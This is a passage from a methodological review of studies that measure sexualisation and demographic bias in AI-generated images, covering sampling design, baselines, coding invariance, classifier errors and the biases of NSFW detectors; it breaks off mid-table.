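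Companies can also change these steps between collection dates. Collecting images on two dates, as Weinmann and colleagues did, helps to detect short-term changes. For a commercial service, researchers should record the date of every image as well as the model's name.

### Why more images may add little information

A generator can produce thousands of pictures from one prompt, but many will be alike. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often generated women have bare shoulders and makes 64 images for each of six prompts, 384 in total. If one prompt mentions a party and another an office, the pictures within each set will resemble each other more than they resemble pictures from the other set. The images are therefore clustered by prompt, and the sample contains fewer than 384 independent observations.

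The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per prompt, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between images from the same prompt. If ρ is 0, images from one prompt are no more alike than images from different prompts. If ρ is 1, each prompt always gives the same result. For example, ρ would be about .2 if half the prompts led to bare shoulders in about 28% of their images and the other half in about 72%.

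With 64 images per prompt and a correlation of .2, the design effect is 1 + 63 × .2, or 13.6. Dividing 384 by 13.6 gives about 28, so the 384 images carry as much information about prompts in general as 28 independent images would.

Spreading the same number of images over more prompts works much better:

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Design effect | Equivalent independent images |
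|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 384 | 13.6 | 28 |
| 24 | 16 | 384 | 4.0 | 96 |
| 96 | 4 | 384 | 1.6 | 240 |
| 384 | 1 | 384 | 1.0 | 384 |

Extra seeds can't make up for having too few prompts. With six prompts and a correlation of .2 between images from the same prompt, even a million images per prompt would give an estimate no more precise than 30 independent images would.

If half the women have bare shoulders, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way for 384 independent images and about 18 points for the equivalent of 28. The true uncertainty is even larger because six prompts are too few to estimate how much results vary between prompts.

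If the researcher only wants to know what a generator returns for "a portrait of a woman", the design effect doesn't apply. Images from 64 different seeds are then 64 observations of what that prompt produces, and more seeds will give a better estimate. The design effect does apply when the researcher uses a few prompts to draw a conclusion about generated images of women in general. Girrbach and colleagues note that earlier studies typically used fewer than 200 prompts and at most 20 images per prompt.

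Each model generated 200 images for each of the 3,217 prompts. The prompts used five wordings, such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague", which protects against an odd result from a single phrase. But the main strength of the design is its thousands of prompts. Researchers with a smaller budget would do better to keep most of the prompts and generate fewer images for each.

Reed and colleagues' comparison of nurses is an easier case. With eight images per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of .2, the design effect is 2.4, so each generator's 96 images provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. The gap of 35 percentage points between Midjourney and Firefly is still statistically significant after this correction.

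Clustering creates more doubt about *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*. Its published sums of squares show that the analysis treated 3,600 ratings as independent. But each image had three ratings, and the raters agreed fairly well about NSFW content (Krippendorff's alpha = .57). If alpha approximates the correlation between ratings of the same image, the design effect is about 2.1, and the standard errors should be roughly 1.5 times as large. The effects of negative words for men and for women would then probably no longer be statistically significant, even before accounting for the four images from each prompt.

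Comparisons between women and men can be more precise if the researcher uses the same prompts for both, changing only the gender word. A party prompt that increases bare shoulders for everyone then has less effect on the gap between women and men. The gap can still vary between prompts, as it did for bare shoulders in Chakraborty and colleagues' study. To account for this, the researcher can calculate one gap for each pair of prompts, average the gaps, and use their spread to estimate the uncertainty.

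### Choosing a baseline

Once researchers have a rate, they still need something to compare it with. Suppose that 40% of generated women and 5% of generated men have bare shoulders. The other numbers in this table are also invented, and they lead to four different conclusions:

| Baseline | Women | Men | Conclusion about the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality between groups | Same rate | Same rate | It treats women and men differently |
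| Real people in similar situations | 20% | 5% | It exaggerates a real difference |
| Stock photographs | 40% | 5% | It reproduces a pattern in stock photographs |
| Advertisements | 60% | 10% | It is milder than advertising |

All four conclusions could be true at once. Equality is the easiest baseline to use because it requires no other data. It also doesn't depend on real-world norms, which is useful if the researcher thinks those norms are part of the problem. But women and men do dress differently, so a gap in the images doesn't by itself show that the generator introduced or exaggerated the difference.

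Real life is harder to use as a baseline. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* describes an analysis in which Sati Heer-Stavert, a general practitioner, compared AI-generated images of doctors with medical workforce data. Such data can show whether a generator produces too few women, but not whether it puts them in low necklines too often, because workforce statistics don't record clothing.

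Men appeared in 13.5% of the images in Reed and colleagues' study and make up about 10% of registered nurses in the United States, so their overall share was fairly realistic. But no comparable figure exists for the 28.8% of images that the researchers coded as sexualised. Hospital dress codes or photographs of nurses on duty would provide a rough baseline for the prompt "nurse today". For "nurse from 1940s", researchers would need photographs from that decade.

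Stock photographs are easier to collect and, like many generated images, often illustrate an idea. *AI, Stock Photography, and Image Banks* (Freixa, Redondo-Arolas and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 images, with traditional stock photographs from Shutterstock and Getty Images and AI-generated images from Lexica and Adobe Stock. The study used standard wording such as "Photography of a smiling person in [location]".

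The traditional stock collections overrepresented women, and the AI-generated images were closer to an equal balance. The AI sources therefore did better if the benchmark is equality, but showed too few women if the benchmark is stock photography. Freixa and colleagues also found that beauty stereotypes, such as makeup and accessories, were common across the images.

The study is a useful model for research on sexualisation, but it needs some changes. Asking for a smiling person rules out any conclusion about smiles. Adobe Stock's AI-generated images come from contributors who chose what to upload, so they aren't a sample of any generator's defaults. A researcher could generate new images from plain prompts, search a stock library for the same words, and have the same coders score both sets without knowing which was which. Even then, the library's search ranking would affect which photographs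 appeared.

Advertising is the natural comparison for codebooks that began there, but it sets a low standard. Advertisers may deliberately use sexual images to attract attention, while someone who types "an accountant" has not asked for one. Magazine covers also set a low standard. On Hatton and Trautner's scale, 83% of the women on *Rolling Stone* covers in the 2000s were at least sexualised. A generator that reached half that rate for plain prompts would still have a serious problem.

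## Comparing demographic groups with the same codebook

If a study finds that a generator sexualises Brazilian women more than British women, the difference could come from the generator or from the codebook. A code has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing for every group compared. Two equally sexualised figures then have the same chance of getting the code, whichever group they belong to:

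P(code | level, group) = P(code | level)

Here "level" is how sexualised the figure really is, and the bar means "given".

Suppose a generator puts the same long-sleeved black top on 100 slim women and 100 larger women. Hatton and Trautner's scale for *Rolling Stone* covers gives 3 points for skin-tight clothes and 0 for unrevealing ones. If coders call the top skin-tight on 5 of the slim women and 40 of the larger women, and unrevealing on the rest, the average clothing score is 0.15 for the slim women and 1.2 for the larger women. A reader would wrongly conclude that the generator dresses larger women more revealingly.

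The coders may have made no mistake, because the top probably does fit more closely on a larger body. But body size produced the difference in scores, so the difference doesn't measure sexualisation. A codebook can reduce the problem by recording the garment (neckline, sleeves, length) separately from how tightly it fits.

Researchers can't observe a figure's true level of sexualisation, so they can't check the equation directly. But they can use an image editor to change a woman's body size while keeping her clothes and pose the same, then give the two versions to different coders. If the codes differ between versions, body size affects them. Whether body size should affect the codes depends on how researchers define sexualisation, and the same question arises when they compare women and men.

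### Rules that differ for women and men

Hatton and Trautner built one difference into their scale. A woman who sits with her legs spread wide gets 2 points for pose, but a man in the same position gets only the 1 point that anyone gets for sitting. Suppose a generator shows 30% of women and 30% of men sitting this way:

| Rule for sitting with legs spread wide | Women's average | Men's average | Gap |
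|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for everyone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 points for everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 points for women, 1 for men | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The generator treats women and men identically, so the whole gap in the last row comes from the rule.

This rule can't explain the main result for *Rolling Stone*. In the 2000s, 24 men were in the middle band and 4 were in the top band. Even if all 24 had been one point short of the top band and had sat with their legs spread wide, scoring them by the women's rule would have put only 28 of the 164 men (17%) in the top band, compared with 61% of the women. Default outputs have much lower scores and smaller gaps, so a single point could matter much more.

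Bare chests are harder to score. At a swimming pool, many people would see a bare-breasted woman as sexual, but few would see a bare-chested man that way. The scale has one variable for "breasts/chest" and gives a bare midriff 2 points on either sex, but its clothing rules don't cover someone who wears trousers and no top.

One solution is to use the same rule for everyone. Abdel Magid and colleagues did this by measuring how much of each visible person was bare skin:

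skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

Each term in the ratio is an area in pixels. The numerator excludes the face so that portraits don't score highly just for showing one.

The same rule can still favour one group. Suppose a man in swimming trunks has 650 units of body skin, 50 of face, 250 of clothes and 50 of hair. Body skin is 650 of his 1,000 units, so he scores 0.65. A woman in a one-piece swimsuit has 500, 50, 300 and 150, so she scores 0.50 and counts as less exposed. Part of the difference comes from her hair. If it covered only 50 units, and the other 100 had hidden only background, she would score 0.56.

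Abdel Magid and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing each picture before and after an optimisation step, so stable differences in hair and swimwear largely cancel out. When that step used PickScore, a reward model trained on users' preferences, skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for female figures as for male figures. They state that the measure implies no moral judgement about skin.

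Alternatively, coding rules can follow social meaning, for instance by counting women's bare chests at a pool but not men's. The best argument for this is Susan Bordo's example of women and men with their trousers around their ankles, which suggests that images with identical scores can still differ in social meaning.

A researcher who assumes that a pose is more sexual on a woman than on a man will find that women are more sexualised, partly because of that assumption. The researcher also adopts the norm behind it. For example, coding women's chests as sexual and men's as neutral follows a standard that some feminists reject.

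A researcher doesn't have to decide how to weight the codes before coding. Coders can record "chest bare" and "legs spread wide" for everyone, and the researcher can then calculate the gap between women and men twice, once with equal weights and once with separate weights taken from viewers' ratings of women and men. If women score higher both times, that conclusion doesn't depend on the weighting. If the two methods give opposite results, as they could for pictures of people at a beach, the study should report both.

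### Saris, headscarves and swimwear

A sari often leaves part of the midriff bare, and many women wear one to the office or to a wedding. A bare midriff adds 2 points, so a woman in such a sari would score higher than a woman in a trouser suit. If 60% of the Indian women in a generator's images wore saris of this kind and all the British women wore suits, the two groups' average clothing scores would differ by 1.2 points, even if none of the clothes were revealing by local standards.

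Exempting the sari altogether would also be wrong, because a generator could draw it with a much lower neckline than women usually wear. It would be better to compare the generated images with photographs of real women wearing saris in similar settings. How often the sari appears is a separate question, because showing nearly every Indian woman in one is a stereotype even if every sari is modest.

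Covered dress can be stereotyped too. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) describes two prompts about Indian people going to school. The generator drew a boylike figure when the prompt included "Hindu" and a girllike figure in a headscarf when it included "Muslim". A codebook that only scores exposed skin would miss the stereotype. Because the religious word also changed the apparent gender, comparing the "Hindu" and "Muslim" images would partly mean comparing boys and girls.

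How often a group appears in swimwear depends partly on the setting. If the prompt "a woman from Brazil" often produces a beach and "a woman from Norway" a living room, the Brazilian women will probably wear less. Comparing only the indoor images would show whether clothing also differs within the same setting. But the prompt didn't specify a beach, so the overall difference still reflects the generator's defaults. A study should report the gap both overall and within each setting.

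Coders bring their own norms to these judgements. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* notes that how sexualised an image appears depends on the viewer's lived experience. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries evaluated generated pictures of their own cultures, and all eight groups asked whether the clothing was appropriate. Ugandan evaluators classed 60% of their images as demeaning, while Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every image but classed none as demeaning.

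The Ugandan pictures may have been worse, or the Ugandan evaluators may have had more reason to find stereotypes insulting. The percentages can't distinguish between these explanations because each group judged different pictures. A study of sexualisation could do so by having coders from both countries code both sets of pictures. If the two groups scored the same pictures differently, their standards would differ, and if both groups scored one set higher, the pictures would differ.

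Local coders can also notice when a detail has a meaning that the codebook leaves out. East Asian participants in *Imagining the Far East* complained of thick eyelashes, heavy blush and other Western-style makeup, and one said it felt "very foreign". In some codebooks, such as the one for the generated nurses, heavy makeup counts as a sign of sexualisation. To these participants, it was also a sign that the generator had drawn an East Asian woman by Western standards.

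### AI-generated women on Weibo

Xie, Tan and Díaz-Soloaga (2025), in *Perpetuating sex gaze in the digital era*, provide a non-Western case. They searched the Chinese social network Weibo for posts from January 2023 to August 2024 that combined the word "female" with terms such as "Midjourney" or "Stable Diffusion". After removing duplicates and using a detector to exclude images that were probably not AI-generated, they kept 823 images containing 734 distinct female figures.

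They coded 19 variables, including these:

| Feature | Share of figures or images |
|---|---|
| No exposed skin | 57% |
| Long hair | 78% |
| Large eyes | 78% |
| Apparent age coded "youth" | 49% |
| Apparent age coded "juvenile" | 40% |
| Medium shot, not full length | 79% |
| Cartoon style | 46% |

A scheme designed for Western advertisements would give most of these figures low scores for clothing. Xie and colleagues write that the images show no extreme sexualisation and draw heavily on traditional Asian dress. The "sex gaze" in their title refers to something broader. Their scheme counts light skin, long hair, large eyes and a small mouth as signs of an ideal that men have shaped.

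This captures a narrow standard of beauty that a count of bare skin would miss. The American Psychological Association's definition of sexualisation also covers such a standard if people equate meeting it with being sexy. But the scheme makes it hard for any conventionally pretty figure to count as evidence against the theory, and the coding can't test the theory if every outcome supports it. Covered women are interpreted as illustrating a traditional ideal, women in armour as having their curves accentuated, and warriors whose faces are hard to see as having lost their femininity.

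The searches also included only women, so the study can't show whether men on Weibo have equally light skin or large eyes. Its reported agreement is high (kappa 0.94), but that single figure covers both easy codes, such as hair length, and judgements, such as whether clothing is "very feminine". The pictures are ones people chose to post, 85% of them in early 2023, so they reveal little about what current generators produce by default.

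The armour can cover a woman's whole body and still accentuate her figure, which is another reason to code body emphasis separately from clothing.

### Women from 27 countries in Stable Diffusion

The best-known comparison of nationalities is *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, a 2023 study by Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan of the now superseded Stable Diffusion 2.1. They combined four words (person, man, woman and person of nonbinary gender) with 27 countries and six continents, in prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru". They added four prompts that named no place, for a total of 136, and generated 50 images for each.

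They weren't looking for sexualisation. They noticed that the generator's safety filter was returning black squares, especially for women from Latin America, and then ran the images through an NSFW detector, a classifier built for content moderation. It scores each image in five categories, including "sexy" and "neutral". The average "sexy" score was 0.04 across all the prompts for men. For women it was 0.26, and their scores varied widely by country:

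| Prompt: woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the generator sexualised Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women. The image scores strongly support this for the first two groups. The researchers counted an image as NSFW if its "sexy" score was higher than its "neutral" score, and on average only the Venezuelan, Colombian, Peruvian and Mexican images met that test. Images of Indian women scored slightly higher than those of American women, and images of Egyptian women scored lower. The conclusion about Indian and Egyptian women therefore depends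 on the researchers' own inspection of the images, in which they saw an emphasis on breasts and hips.

Ethiopian and Japanese women had the lowest scores, so the table doesn't show a simple division between white women and women of colour either. An average for all women of colour would have hidden both the highest and the lowest scores.

The detector's scores are supposed to be probabilities, so "sexy" and "neutral" shouldn't add up to more than 1, but they do in nine of the table's eleven rows. For Colombia, they add up to 1.24. The table gives British women a score of 0.16, but the text gives 0.11. The table is safer to use as a rough ranking than as a measure of how much more sexualised one group was than another.

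The filter also affected the comparison. It blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, and those 17 were probably among the most sexual.

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that the bias might come from the detector rather than Stable Diffusion. They reply that earlier research found the detector missed images people considered NSFW, so it would tend to understate the problem. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a detector could miss many images overall and still miss fewer of Latin American women than of Japanese women, which would create a difference between the two groups' results.

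The gap between Venezuela and Japan is probably too large for detector bias alone to explain. The generator's training data are a plausible cause. According to a Bloomberg report cited in a later audit of Stable Diffusion, 20% of the captions for "Latina" in that data contained explicit terms.

### Gender, race and attribute in 26,400 images

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) carried out that later audit in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, a study of algorithmic lookism, in which software systematically favours people because of how they look. Their prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white woman or man, either with no other description or with one of ten attributes, such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" or "unintelligent". They generated 200 images for each combination with each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

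Most of the audit concerns faces, but Doh and colleagues also looked at the uncropped pictures. Women had bare necks and shoulders or visible cleavage more often than men, whatever attribute the prompt named and in both versions of the generator. An NSFW detector also flagged images of women more often. Doh and colleagues chart the flag rates for each combination of race and attribute, but their conclusion about exposure concerns gender.

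Doh and colleagues warn that such detectors may be biased, because they tend to flag women as sexually suggestive more often than men. Their study and Ghosh and Caliskan's both used detectors by the same developer, Gant Laborde, so the two studies don't provide independent evidence. If these detectors are too sensitive to women's skin, that could have skewed both sets of results. The observations of necklines and shoulders are better evidence here because they don't depend on a detector.

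The attributes did affect the women's appearance in other ways. In the newer version, "unhappy" women looked older and less groomed and wore no makeup, while "happy" women looked young and polished. A researcher comparing sexualisation across attributes would therefore also be comparing ages and makeup.

### Testing current generators

The most thorough comparison of demographic groups for current models measures attractiveness rather than sexualisation. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney version 8. Their prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sex terms and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. The researchers scored 51,300 faces with three programs, each trained on a different set of judgements.

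The programs' results differed on gender. SCUT scored men slightly higher than women (by 0.15 standard deviations), while MEBeauty scored women higher by 0.92, so a researcher using only one program could have confidently reported either result. The programs were much more consistent about which racial groups scored lowest. All three ranked faces from prompts with the words Ethiopian, Black or Nigerian in the bottom three places.

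That agreement could reflect a bias shared by all three, so Alvero and colleagues also ran the programs on photographs of real people:

| Program | White–Black gap in photographs | White–Black gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

They then compared generated faces with photographs within each racial group. If a program scores every white face 0.3 too high, the extra 0.3 applies to both generated images and photographs, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. The increase in score from photographs to generated images was still larger for white faces than for Black faces, by 0.45 to 0.73 standardised units.

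This is the most useful part of the study for research on sexualisation. Before comparing generated women from two groups, a researcher could give the same coders or detector photographs of real women from both groups in the same clothes and poses. Any gap between the two groups' scores on the photographs would estimate how far the measurement favours one group. The method assumes that the bias is equally strong for photographs and generated images, which may be wrong if, for instance, the generator lights dark skin badly. It also needs suitable photographs. The SOBEM set, which shows each of ten women in a shirt and in a bra, would be ideal if the women were not all white.

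Content filters on current commercial services can distort comparisons between demographic groups. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites research by Balestri in which ChatGPT-4o restricted sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content, and the images it generated showed similar differences.

### Deciding who belongs to which group

All these comparisons require the researcher to assign each figure a gender, race or age. A generated figure doesn't have these in the way a person does, and nobody can ask it how it identifies. The researcher either takes the group from the prompt or codes it from the picture, and the two can differ.

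When mistakes are random, they shrink the gap. Suppose a generator gives bare shoulders to 40% of one group and 10% of another, and that 10% of the figures in each labelled group really belong to the other. The measured rates become 37% and 13%, so a gap of 30 percentage points looks like 24. In general:

measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true gap

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrongly labelled figures in the two groups.

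But mistakes are often not random. Doh and colleagues tested three gender classifiers on their images and counted an answer as correct if it matched the prompt. For plain prompts in the newer version of Stable Diffusion, these were the results for women:

| Classifier | Asian women | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 98.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepFace | 77.5% | 58.5% | 93.5% |
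| FairFace | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

When the prompt asked for an unhappy Black woman, InsightFace classified only 1% of the images as showing women. FairFace recognised nearly all the Black women from the plain prompts as women, so the other two classifiers probably misread those images, rather than the generator having drawn men.

Such errors can widen a gap as well as narrow it. Suppose a sample has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 2% of the men have bare shoulders. Of the women, 300 wear makeup and 40% of these have bare shoulders, while 700 wear none and 10% of these have bare shoulders. The true rate for women is 19%, a gap of 17 points. If a classifier labels 95% of the women with makeup as women but only half of those without, it will count 365 women as men. The measured rates are then about 23.5% for women and 4.5% for men, a gap of 19 points.

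Human coders can make the same mistake if they use clothing to decide who is a woman. They are then more likely to label a figure with a low neckline as a woman, and the neckline is counted again as evidence of how the generator dresses women. As a precaution, some coders can judge gender from the face alone, cropped as in Doh and colleagues' face analysis, while others code clothes and pose with the face covered.

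Good agreement between coders doesn't remove the problem. Weinmann and colleagues sorted every figure into "woman" or "man", and their two coders agreed on every image they both coded. Their agreement shows that the coders shared conventions for reading gender and that the generators followed those conventions closely.

Race is even harder to code. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone but found that lighting and shading changed the estimates too much, and that skin tone ignores features such as hair texture. Instead, they had a program compare each generated image with photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, and find which group's photographs it most resembled. They describe the result as perceived similarity to a group, which is more accurate than saying the program detected the figure's race.

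The label in a prompt can also cover more people than the images show. According to Doh and colleagues, both versions of Stable Diffusion generated "Asian" people with only Northeast Asian features. A result for "Asian women" would therefore not cover Indian women, who were near the middle of Ghosh and Caliskan's table, while Japanese women were at the bottom. Alvero and colleagues found that "Nigerian" and "Black" produced different scores, as did "Mexican" and "Hispanic/Latino". Researchers should report the exact words in their prompts and avoid merging nationalities into a racial category afterwards.

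### Non-binary prompts and small groups

"Non-binary" describes how a person identifies, which coders can't see in an image. Researchers can therefore compare images generated from different prompts, such as "a non-binary person" and "a woman", but shouldn't ask coders to pick out the non-binary figures. This comparison shows how a generator responds to the word "non-binary". Ghosh and Caliskan found an average "sexy" score of 0.10 for non-binary prompts, between the scores for men and women. Some of the non-binary prompts, including those for Brazil and Russia, produced black squares.

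Sex-specific rules also work poorly for non-binary figures. Hatton and Trautner's scale gives a figure sitting with legs spread wide either 1 point or 2, depending on the figure's sex. The coder would have to guess whether a non-binary figure is "really" a woman or a man, and the guess would affect the score. Applying the same rules to every figure avoids this problem. Weinmann and colleagues left out a non-binary category and said so, which is better than sorting such figures into two groups without telling readers.

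Combining race with gender is also difficult because each combination needs its own images. Abdel Magid and colleagues used six racial or ethnic terms, two genders and 35 situations, such as riding a bike, but reported the increase in skin exposure only for women and men as a whole. A large increase for Latina women and a small one for white women could produce the same average as a moderate increase for every group.

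If the true rates of revealing clothing are 20% for one group and 10% for another, a study with 50 independent images per group could easily miss the difference, because the margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points either way. A researcher needs about 200 images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Testing whether the gap between women and men is larger for one race than for another takes even more images, because the calculation involves four groups and the uncertainty of all four adds up. Detecting a 10-point difference between two gender gaps takes roughly 400 images per group, about twice as many as detecting a 10-point difference between two groups.

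A study with six racial categories, two genders and three age bands has 36 groups, which at 200 images each requires 7,200 images per generator. The 36 groups form 630 pairs, and even if no groups truly differed, about 30 pairs would show a difference at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers should therefore pick a few comparisons in advance, such as those that test a known stereotype, and give those groups more images.

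### Apparent age and the law

Apparent age affects every other comparison. People expect different clothes on a woman of 25 and a woman of 70, so a generator that makes one group look younger may also seem to dress it differently. Doh and colleagues found that both women and men looked younger in the newer version of Stable Diffusion, though they estimated age with a program that they warn could be biased. Age is even harder to judge in drawings, where large eyes and small features may be conventions of the style rather than signs of age.

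Age also sets a legal limit on the research. Many countries prohibit sexual images of minors, whether photographed or computer-generated, and some consider how old the figure looks. A generated figure has no date of birth, so its creator can't prove that the figure is an adult. An academic purpose and ethics committee approval don't necessarily protect a researcher who generates or keeps an illegal image.

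Researchers therefore need legal advice before they collect anything, and a written procedure for images in which someone might look under age. Prompts should specify an adult, such as "a 40-year-old woman". The study then can't measure the model's default age, but it can still measure the defaults for clothing, pose and framing. If someone in an image still looks as though they might be under age, coders should stop and follow the procedure. They shouldn't copy or share the image, or score it for sexualisation.

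The study can still report how many images it excluded for each group, as it would for refusals. If a generator makes one group look younger, the study will exclude more of that group's images, and the remaining ones may poorly represent how the generator portrays the group.

Existing datasets carry the same risk. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that an earlier study found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, the public collection of generated images used to train PickScore. Researchers should check what is known about a collection before downloading it, because merely possessing such material may be an offence.

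## Automated coding with nudity detectors and multimodal models

A comparison of 36 demographic groups can require 7,200 images per generator, which would take human coders weeks. A program can process them in hours and spares people from looking at explicit pictures. Researchers use NSFW detectors and multimodal models for this. Multimodal models are general-purpose AI models that can answer typed questions about an image.

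### What a detector's scores mean

Gant Laborde's detector gives each image five scores, which should add up to 1: porn, "sexy", hentai (pornographic drawings), other drawings and neutral.

Whether an image counts as sexualised depends on how the researcher uses the detector's scores. A portrait might score .35 for neutral, .30 for sexy, .25 for porn, .05 for hentai and .05 for other drawings. Wolfe and colleagues counted images that the detector classified as porn, sexy or hentai, so this one would count as neutral. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, counted only images that scored above .7 for porn. *Large image datasets* (2020), an audit of photo collections used to train AI, added the porn, sexy and hentai scores together, which would give this portrait .60. By that measure, the "bikini" photographs in ImageNet, a well-known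 collection, averaged .86, so a competitive swimmer could score as high as a woman posing on a bed.

Each score is the program's confidence that a label applies, not a measure of how sexualised someone looks. Jeff Barr's announcement of Amazon's image moderation service included sample output that gave 83.55% for both "Suggestive" and "Female Swimwear Or Underwear". A sharp photograph of a modest swimsuit could score higher than a blurred one of lingerie.

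Moderation labels combine features that media researchers code separately. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories. One is "racy", whose definition includes skimpy clothes, provocative poses and close-ups of sensitive body areas, so a single rating covers clothing, pose and framing. The rating is a likelihood such as "possible" or "very likely", and Google Cloud advises customers to choose a cut-off based on their tolerance for false positives. That is sensible for a website, but a researcher could raise or lower the measured rate of sexualisation by moving the cut-off.

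Some labels also have different rules for women and men. An earlier label list from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, put "Barechested Male" under "Suggestive" and had no matching label for women. Hive's *Visual Moderation* puts visible female nipples in its explicit class, along with sex acts and textbook illustrations of genitals. These rules may suit the websites that buy these services, but a study that used them would code a bare chest differently depending on the person's sex.

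Companies also revise their labels. AWS added 26 labels and a third level to its list in February 2024 (AWS, 2024), so counts from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### What CLIP linked with partly clothed women

Wolfe and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP, which developers built into many early image generators. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists for a picture and a matching caption should be similar. They used the SOBEM photographs of women in a shirt and in a bra.

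For each photograph of an angry woman, Wolfe and colleagues calculated how much better it matched phrases such as "angry person" than the same phrases without "angry":

s = average similarity to "angry" phrases − average similarity to plain phrases

They then compared the two outfits:

d = (average s in a shirt − average s in a bra) / standard deviation of s across all the pictures

A positive d means that CLIP linked the emotion more strongly with the clothed women. For clearly visible anger, d was positive in all nine models and statistically significant in seven, with values up to 1.37. For clearly visible sadness, d was significant in five. The results for happiness were mixed, and one model linked it significantly more strongly with the bra pictures.

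That exception was ViT-L/14, which also showed no significant effect for anger or sadness. Stable Diffusion used this version of CLIP to encode prompts, so the evidence is weakest for the model most relevant to image generation. The study also did not test other eye-catching clothes for comparison. A large hat might weaken the match with "angry person" too, because it gives CLIP something else to match.

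A captioning program built on CLIP used words for emotion less than half as often for the pictures of women in bras, although the women had posed with the same expressions. If a researcher used such a program to record whether figures show a readable emotion, partly clothed women would seem less expressive than they are, and the study would overstate how much the images objectify them.

Wolfe and colleagues also tested the models on photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, after removing any that were sexually suggestive. In eight of the nine models, photographs of female executives matched phrases such as "person to kiss" more closely, relative to job titles, than photographs of male executives did. An automated coder with the same associations could rate a woman in a suit as more sexual than a man in a suit.

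### Why an alpha of .86 isn't agreement

Wolfe and colleagues also ran Laborde's detector on pictures from two early generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The detector flagged outputs for female prompts far more often than for male ones, including at some ages under 18.

To check the detector, two of the researchers independently coded 200 VQGAN-CLIP images from prompts for 18-year-olds, half of them female and half male:

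| | Female prompts flagged | Male prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 75% | 9% |
| Annotator 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Detector | 47% | 3% |

They report a Cronbach's alpha of .86 for the two annotators and the detector together. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it estimates how consistent the combined score of several raters would be:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' variances / variance of their total)

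Here k is the number of raters. The formula does not correct for chance agreement. If one person always rated images two points higher than another on a seven-point scale, alpha would be 1 even though they never gave the same rating. Adding raters also increases alpha. If every pair of raters correlates at .5 and their scores vary equally, alpha is .67 for two raters, .75 for three and .91 for ten.

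The published percentages and alphas are enough to reconstruct most of the underlying counts, and from those the kappas:

| Pair | Images both flagged | Images only one flagged | Percent agreement | Cronbach's alpha | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 80 or 81 | 24 or 22 | 88% or 89% | Not reported | .76 or .78 |
| Annotator 1 and detector | 49 | 36 | 82% | .79 | .61 |
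| Annotator 2 and detector | 50 | 50 | 75% | .73 | .50 |

The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, but the detector's agreement with either of them was below the usual minimum of .67.

Nearly all the disagreements were images the detector missed. Annotator 2 flagged all 50 of the detector's images and 50 more. Wolfe and colleagues point out that the detector flagged fewer images than either annotator, so it wasn't simply too quick to flag women. It also seems to have missed a larger share of the sexualised men than of the sexualised women. Judged against annotator 2, it found 47 of 88 sexualised images for the female prompts (53%) and 3 of 12 for the male prompts (25%), though the male figure is very uncertain. Because of these misses, the detector's ratio of female to male flags was 16 to 1, compared with 7 or 8 to 1 for the annotators.

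### How often detectors wrongly flag women

Journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested moderation tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon for The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023). Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for raciness and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. In photographs he took of himself, Mauro scored below 22% when bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% with the bra held beside him.

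Mauro's test is convincing about the cause because the man and his chest stayed the same. The tool responded to a garment that mostly women wear, even when nobody was wearing it. But a few chosen photographs can't show how often such errors occur. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The Guardian that initial results didn't suggest a higher rate of false positives for women, but the article gives no figures.

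Leu and colleagues provide rates. They ran three detectors on more than 22,000 photographs from two collections that they treated as free of NSFW images, so every flag counted as a false positive:

| Detector | Web photographs: women | Web photographs: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
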